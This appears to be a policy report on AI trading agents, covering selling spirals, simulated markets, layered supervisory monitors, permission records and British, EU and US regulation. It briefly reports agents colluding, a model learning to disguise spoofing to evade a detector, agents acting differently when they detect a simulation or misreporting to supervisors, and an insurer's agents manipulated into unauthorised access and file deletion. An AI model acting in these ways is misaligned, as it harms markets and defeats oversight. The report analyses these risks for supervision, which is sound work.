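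High-frequency trading races involve small sums per trade but large sums in total. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used the London Stock Exchange's message records to show that these races made up about a fifth of trading in the largest British shares. They estimated that ending the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity by 17%. That estimate is based on data from continuous trading, not from a market that had switched away from it.

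A large market can run by matching orders in batches. Taiwan's stock exchange did so, most recently every five seconds, until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Other exchanges have added a speed bump, a short delay before an order reaches the matching engine. The American exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds.

The evidence on speed bumps is mixed. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began imposing a delay of a few milliseconds on orders that would trade immediately, while exempting certain market makers' quotes. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), by Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues, concluded that this protected market makers on Alpha but worsened trading conditions elsewhere. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), by researchers at the Bank of Canada, found no effect on trading costs across the market. The delay applied to only some orders on one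 exchange, so both studies are weak evidence about slowing a whole market equally.

### What slower trading leaves unsolved

Batch auctions would work best against races to trade on old prices, but they would also make some decoy orders riskier. If the exchange keeps orders sealed until the auction, a spoofer's bid has to go through at least one auction before anybody sees it, and it might trade there. The spoofer could still place a bid too low to trade, let the exchange publish it with the other unfilled orders, and withdraw it before the next auction.

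Holding an auction every tenth of a second would give a venue time to run more automatic checks, but would not give a person time to read an alert. It would also do little about selling spirals. The steepest part of the fall in futures in 2010 lasted four and a half minutes, long enough for 2,700 such auctions, and agents that sell after every fall in price would sell in one auction after another. A false news report would mislead all of its readers whether they traded within a microsecond or a minute. LLM agents often need seconds to decide, so the change would hardly affect them.

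Collusion would also survive batch auctions. Dou and colleagues' Q-learning agents learned to hold back their trading in a market that already matched each period's orders at a single price. Much longer intervals between auctions might weaken collusion that relies on punishment, because a delayed penalty deters less than an immediate one, but a tenth of a second is far too short to have that effect. Publishing a single clean price after each auction could even make it easier for agents to notice when a rival has traded more than usual.

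## Supervision across firms and markets

A circuit breaker responds to prices, so it can't act until they have moved. A supervisor can look for danger earlier because it can demand information from every firm it oversees. In the feedback loop described earlier, each firm knows its own agent's selling rule, but only someone who can question all the firms can find out how many agents follow it. Prices fall 10% if 18 agents follow the rule, compared with 2% if 10 do.

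### What supervisors cannot yet see or control

Supervisors would struggle to carry out that count today because they receive order data the next day or later. They can only reconstruct a four-minute crash after it has happened.

Supervisors also know little about which AI models are behind the orders. The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms every two years, while suppliers release new models every few months. Even an up-to-date list of suppliers could mislead. Suppose 100 funds buy trading software from ten suppliers, each with ten customers. The market looks varied, but if seven of the suppliers built their software on the same LLM, 70 funds share a model. Even the funds may not know this. GFMA, a trade body for firms in financial markets, told the FSB that AI inside ordinary third-party products and supply chains can be hard to see into.

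Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann (2025), writing for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, want supervisors to record how each department of a firm uses AI. The record would include the type of system, how its developers trained it and where the firm got it. It would reveal the 70 funds only if suppliers had to disclose what their products are built on.

Supervisors have the least authority over the companies that make the models. In Britain, regulators can set rules for a technology supplier once the Treasury has designated it a "critical third party". Breeden (2026) confirmed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Treasury had not designated any supplier by April. The EU's financial supervisors moved faster, naming 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft,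 but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Designation would solve only part of the problem, because the British regime is meant to manage the risk that a supplier's service fails or is disrupted. That does not include the risk that a model works as intended for each customer but leads them all to sell at once.

### Testing many agents together

A supervisor can study such a model in a simulated market before it does any harm. In each round, agents receive prices and news and decide what to buy or sell. The software then calculates a new price from their total orders. Researchers can repeat the same bad news with different agents, which is impossible in a real market.

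Suppose 100 simulated fund managers receive the same bad news. In one run they follow a variety of fixed rules, and in the other they are LLMs. Each $10 million of net sales lowers the price by 0.05%, as in the feedback loop. (All figures are invented.)

| | Fixed rules | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who sell $10 million of shares | 40 | 70 |
| Managers who buy $10 million of shares | 30 | 10 |
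| Managers who do nothing | 30 | 20 |
| Total orders | $700 million | $800 million |
| Net sales | $100 million | $600 million |
| Fall in price | 0.5% | 3% |

The LLMs are hardly more active than the fixed rules, but their orders don't cancel out as the rules' orders did. A firm that examined its own manager would see one ordinary sale.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, is preparing a comparison of this kind with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some portfolio managers are LLM agents and others follow fixed rules. The researchers will study how the LLMs interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more alike. BIS also plans to examine whether the agents amplify stress, and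 to test ways of changing their behaviour. It has promised a proof of concept and a report. In June 2026 BIS listed the project as ongoing and had published no results.

If researchers change only the agents and the price falls further, they know that the agents caused the difference within that simulation. They can also test whether the difference disappears when managers use several models, read different news or face a cap on daily sales, which would help a supervisor choose between remedies.

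A supervisor can't use the same experiment to estimate how likely a crash is in a real market. That likelihood depends on how much money each real agent controls, what instructions its owner gave it and who is willing to buy. An LLM given market data from March 2020 may also identify the pandemic and draw on training data showing that prices recovered, so researchers need to test it on invented histories or events from after its training. It may also detect that the market is a simulation and behave differently.

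Rare events are hard to rule out too. If no selling spiral appears in 300 independent runs, its frequency in the simulator could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With 100 LLM managers each making one decision on each of 250 trading days, those runs would take 7.5 million decisions, or $75,000 at a hypothetical price of one cent each. Project Logos concerns portfolio managers, so its results will have limited relevance to software that places orders within milliseconds.

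### Direct links and automatic support

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that periodic reports and inspections are too slow for the rapid crises they expect AI to bring. They want supervisors to go beyond simulated agents by running their own AI systems and linking them directly to firms' systems. They would put supervisory staff in charge of these AI systems rather than the IT department.

Suppose a supervisor has such a link to the 18 firms in the feedback loop. Its system asks each firm's system what it would do if the share fund fell by 3%. Each replies that it would sell $30 million. Together, these sales would total $540 million and lower the price by another 2.7%. The supervisor's system then asks about a further fall of 2.7%, and the planned sales total $486 million. Within seconds, and before anyone has sold shares, the supervisor learns that each round of selling would be 90% as large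 as the last and that the total fall would approach 30%.

Danielsson and Uthemann also propose emergency support that starts automatically, while firms' systems are still deciding whether to pull out. An authority could lend to funds so that they don't have to sell, or buy assets itself. If it had promised to buy $100 million of the share fund for each 1% fall, its purchases would offset the sales of ten agents. The fund would then fall 5% in total, and the authority would spend $500 million.

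People take much longer to arrange such support. British government bonds began falling sharply on 23 September 2022, after the government announced large tax cuts. The Bank of England announced five days later, on 28 September, that it would buy bonds.

A faster response leaves less time to check for mistakes. Suppose the trigger goes off by mistake on one trading day in 1,000 and a real crisis happens once in 20 years, or 5,000 trading days. The authority would make about five mistaken purchases for every useful one. If the bad news driving prices down were true, it would also overpay for the shares. However, reliable support might prevent some runs from starting, much as deposit insurance does, because a fund that expects prices to hold has less reason to sell.

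Firms could exploit both parts of the design. A fund that expects a public buyer may take larger risks in quiet times, and a trader who knows the price at which the authority will buy can push the market down to that price and sell to the authority. A firm's agent could also report to the supervisor that it would hold its assets in a crisis, then sell them when one came. The supervisor could guard against false reports by running its own copy of the agent on disguised data, though it would need a new copy after every update.

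Even in an honest conversation, a supervisor's questions can cause trouble by revealing its concerns. If the supervisor's system suddenly asks 18 firms what they would do if a certain bank failed, their agents may infer that the supervisor is worried about that bank. To avoid this, the system would have to ask about many banks every day so that no single question stood out.

The supervisor's system might also make the same errors as the firms. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest developing it with a local supplier, mainly to keep control of confidential data. But if the supplier builds it on the same open LLM that the firms use, the supervisor's system may treat the same false news report as true.

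Legal limits on sharing data are another obstacle. Danielsson and Uthemann propose getting around them with federated learning, in which each authority trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends the others only the model's updated parameters. They are too confident in saying that there is practically no way to recover individual records from those parameters. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed images and text from the updates that participants exchange in training of this kind. Adding random noise to the updates makes reconstruction harder but the model less accurate.

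Automatic support also needs legal authority, because someone has to be accountable for the public money. In 2022 the UK Treasury agreed to cover any losses on the Bank of England's bond purchases. For an automatic scheme, ministers would have to accept the rule and its possible losses in advance, without knowing what kind of crisis would trigger it.

### Four layers of control

*The Agentic Regulator*, by Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, proposes a different design, with four layers of supervision spread across firms, public authorities and auditors. These layers could apply, for example, when one of a fund's agents places misleading offers through one broker while another agent buys shares through a second broker.

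| Layer | Who runs it | What it might notice | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor beside each model | The firm | One agent keeps cancelling large offers | Slow or isolate the agent within milliseconds |
| Controls across the firm | The firm | The other agent buys just after each offer appears | Restrict both agents |
| AI agents that watch the whole market | The supervisor | The same pattern appears at several firms | Ask people to investigate, or send firms compulsory new limits |
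| Independent audit | Outside auditors | A control did not work, or a record is missing | Report the failure |

Kurshan and colleagues write in their abstract that a case study on spoofing shows these controls isolating harmful behaviour in real time. The case study is only an illustration, because nobody built or tested the four layers. They took detectors from earlier simulation studies and described where they would fit. One came from Byrd's experiment with an agent that learned to stop spoofing. In another study, a model learned to disguise its spoofing as market making. When researchers used a detector against it, in the end the model could escape detection only by making markets without spoofing.

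Those studies support giving each model its own monitor, at least in a simulator. They provide no evidence about detecting a scheme spread across several firms, or about how many honest traders the complete system would stop.

Several monitors can raise more false alarms than one, or far fewer, depending on how the system combines their results. Suppose three monitors examine the same 10 million order sequences, of which 100 are harmful. Each catches 90% of the harmful sequences and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

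| When the system raises an alert | Harmful sequences caught | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor working alone flags the sequence | 90 | 10,000 |
| Any of three independent monitors flags it | Nearly 100 | 30,000 |
| At least two of three independent monitors flag it | 97 | 30 |
| At least two of three identical monitors flag it | 90 | 10,000 |

Requiring two independent monitors to agree would almost eliminate the false alerts. If the monitors made identical mistakes, requiring agreement would bring no benefit, and real monitors would fall somewhere in between. These numbers support Kurshan and colleagues' recommendation to use varied and partly redundant components. But agreement is possible only where at least two monitors can observe the behaviour, and nobody below the supervisor can observe a scheme that spans several firms.

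The supervisor may also fail to notice when a client places and cancels offers through one broker while buying through another. Kurshan and colleagues propose sending the supervisor anonymised, aggregated data to protect confidentiality. Totals from the two brokers would not reveal that the cancelled offers and the purchases belonged to the same client. To show this, the data would need to include individual orders and give each client the same code at every firm, which would protect confidentiality less well.

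The firm runs the first two layers, so it could train its agents until they pass its own monitors. The supervisor's monitors are harder to train against as long as firms cannot query them freely. Compulsory updates are also risky because a faulty one would reach every firm at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Stephen T, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, warned that automatic freezes and disconnections at several institutions at once could strain liquidity or the settlement of payments.

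Finally, the law would have to decide who is responsible for a control the supervisor imposed. If a compulsory limit stops an agent halfway through a hedge and the firm loses $3 million, the firm will reasonably ask the supervisor to pay. A supervisor that sets requirements and leaves firms to write the software avoids most of this problem but gives up some speed.

### Which agent acted, for whom and with what permission

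Either design depends on knowing who is behind each order. Transaction reports in Britain and the EU already identify the person or algorithm responsible for an investment decision and the one responsible for executing it. But each firm chooses its own codes for algorithms, and a code doesn't show which model the algorithm uses or what its owner allowed it to do.

A more complete record for the pension fund's purchase might look like this.

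| Question | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Which system acted? | Agent 0417, with the exact versions of its LLM and its execution software |
| For whom? | The pension fund, under the firm's head of trading |
| With what permission? | Buy up to 10,000 shares of one company at £10.21 or less, before 4.30 p.m. today |
| What information did it have? | Prices, news and messages, with the time each arrived |
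| What did it do? | Every order, cancellation and request for approval |

The fund manager could sign the permission digitally. The manager's software would combine the text with a secret key to produce a signature, which the broker could check with a matching public key. If anyone changed 10,000 shares to 100,000, the check would fail. An expiry time and a unique number would stop anyone from using the permission twice.

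Agents often pass work to other agents, and whatever permission an agent passes on has to be deducted from its own. Suppose a manager approves the purchase of 10,000 shares. If the first agent lets two others buy 5,000 each, it can't buy any itself. If it could give each of them the full 10,000, they could buy twice what the manager approved.

A signature proves what the manager allowed, but investigators also need to know how the agent used that permission. In its response to the FSB, MSP Advisory proposed that an outside examiner should be able to reconstruct events without help from the people who made the decisions. The firm would have to write its records at the time, link them to whoever acted, and make any later change detectable. One way to make changes detectable is to store with each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Changing an old entry then breaks every later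 link, but this method can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

MSP Advisory would let investigators use an LLM's written reasoning to decide where to look, but not as proof of how the model reached a decision.

### From a record to a remedy

Suppose a private investor finds that an agent has bought $10,000 of a risky fund, and says they authorised only $1,000. If the signed permission was for $1,000, the broker should not have accepted the order and ought to reverse the loss. If it was for $10,000 and the agent followed it, the loss is probably the customer's, unless the broker worded the permission misleadingly. But if the agent bought the fund because of a hidden command on a web page, even a record of exactly what happened may not settle who should pay, because the customer chose the agent, one company built it, another supplied its LLM, and the broker connected it to the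 market.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect it to be difficult, and often impossible, to divide responsibility among the firm, its supplier, individual executives and the model's developers. They warn that firms may prefer systems nobody can examine if enforcement punishes the wrong people. They also point out that fines and lost bonuses do not deter an algorithm.

However, fines do matter to the people who decide to use the algorithm. The law could make the firm compensate its customer first and recover the money from a supplier later, so that the customer need not wait for them to settle a dispute over the model. It could also treat missing records as evidence against the firm, so that firms would gain much less from using an opaque system. These measures would work less well for the Robinhood customers who choose their own agents, because no firm has clearly taken responsibility for the agents'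 decisions.

In Britain, regulators can penalise senior managers personally if their firm breaks a rule in their area of responsibility and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Good records therefore expose careless managers, but they also help careful ones defend themselves by showing, for example, that the agent stayed within tested limits or that staff stopped it promptly when it did not.

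The rules for AI agents are still unsettled. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has called for clarity about liability and accountability in cases of fraud or error, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to work with firms, other regulators and AI developers on a framework covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, and accountability for what the agents do.

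The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If a hard block stops an agent from selling $1 billion of shares by mistake, nobody loses money, but other firms may have the same fault. The threshold for reporting will matter, because if 200 firms each reported ten blocked orders a day, the FCA would receive 2,000 reports and might overlook an important one. GFMA wants AI incident reports to fit into existing systems for reporting cyber and technology incidents, so that firms don't have to report the same event twice.

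### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The broadest international guidance on AI in finance is voluntary. The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's twelve practices. Four concern the whole firm: oversight by senior leaders, clear responsibilities, AI risk management, and keeping skills and controls up to date. The other eight apply to individual uses of AI and cover assessing risk, choosing a suitable system, managing data, understanding how the system reaches its results, testing and monitoring it, human oversight, cyber security, and outside suppliers.

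The final version contains more about agents than the June draft. In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. PYMNTS reports that the FSB also asks firms to recognise the risks of not adopting AI, such as a weaker ability to detect cyber threats.

In its draft, the FSB called the practices a "menu" that firms could use. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not develop the draft practices for the risks of frontier AI models, although some would help firms respond to those risks. The practices are voluntary, but Skadden (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026) expects them to influence supervisors in many countries. If national law requires "appropriate" controls, for instance, a supervisor can ask a firm why its controls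 fall short of what the FSB recommends.

The guidance is weaker on harm that no single firm causes. The FSB reasons that responsible adoption by firms reduces the risk to the financial system. That is true of accidents like Knight's, but not necessarily of a selling spiral. A similar gap exists inside firms. Ramasamy S, another respondent to the consultation, pointed out that firms usually check models, and assign responsibility for them, one at a time. It is then unclear who is responsible for risks that arise when one AI component passes its output to another.

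### Policy in Britain, America and the EU

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused Britain's financial authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. It asked for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year.

Breeden rejected the accusation on the Bank's behalf in April. She pointed to guidance on managing models, the survey of firms, regular meetings with experts, and research on whether trading agents behave alike. She said the Bank was analysing AI scenarios that would feed into its wider stress tests, and was working to add AI to tests of cyber security and operations. She also said Treasury officials were still gathering evidence on critical third parties.

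The Bank has done more than wait, but most of what Breeden listed is monitoring, research and guidance. Her list includes no test that connects firms' real agents to each other, and no new binding rule for agents. The Bank can reply that few firms give agents broad autonomy, so a binding rule would have had little to govern. Breeden's own position was less settled by June, when she said that agents reacting in unison could amplify market swings and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

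Legal 500 reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October that the regulator would use its existing powers to the full before asking for any new ones. He added that the boundary of regulation may eventually need to move, because AI tools that give general information instead of personal recommendations currently fall outside it. He regards whether to move it as a decision for society and Parliament.

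American regulators have relied mainly on general rules. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest created by predictive technology, including AI. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, which left rules such as the Market Access Rule to cover trading agents. FINRA told its members in June 2024 that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. In December 2025 it added a discussion of agents to its annual oversight report, warning that they may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and take so many steps that their results become hard to trace.

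The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for uses it classifies as high-risk. In finance, those uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. An AI trading agent in the EU therefore falls mainly under the existing rules for trading algorithms, such as RTS 6, whether or not it contains an LLM.

No single authority can supervise an AI model used worldwide. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called in November for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test new AI models before and after their release.

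### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

An argument for keeping rules technology-neutral is that a false price signal misleads investors equally whether it comes from a person, a rule-based program or an LLM. Knight lost $460 million through software that used no AI. A rule that applied only to AI would miss such accidents, encourage firms to argue that their software was not AI, and penalise firms that replaced a conventional program with a safer AI system.

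Technology also changes faster than law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 without specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. In response to a 2022 paper, many firms told the Bank and the FCA that existing rules did not prevent them from adopting AI safely. Their responses are evidence that firms can work with the rules, but not that the rules protect everyone else.

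The case for new rules is that general rules depend on facts that AI agents make harder to establish. Intent is one example, since an agent may find a manipulative strategy that nobody chose. Selling spirals are another problem, because a rule addressed to one firm hardly applies when every firm behaves reasonably. Kurshan and colleagues add that existing risk management often assumes a stable model that a firm can validate once, whereas agents may keep learning. Conduct rules for trading firms, however neutral, also give supervisors no authority over the companies that supply the firms' models.

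Most of these objections concern what supervisors know and whom they can regulate, not what counts as misconduct. Legislators could therefore require records of agents' permissions, a register of the models behind trading systems and tests of many agents together, while keeping the ban on manipulation technology-neutral. These duties would still need a definition of an agent, but a mistake in it would lead to an unnecessary or missing record, which is less serious than making an honest trade illegal.

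The harder question is when to introduce new rules. Suppose a rule would cost firms £50 million a year and prevent a £2 billion loss. It is worth having once the yearly chance of that loss exceeds 2.5%. If the chance is 1% today and doubles every year, it will pass 2.5% during the second year. If the rule takes two years to write, regulators would have to start writing it while it still looks too expensive. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A detailed rule could also be obsolete by the time it took effect. That favours starting with records and registers, which would be useful however agents develop, and waiting for evidence from simulations and near-misses before setting rules on how agents trade.
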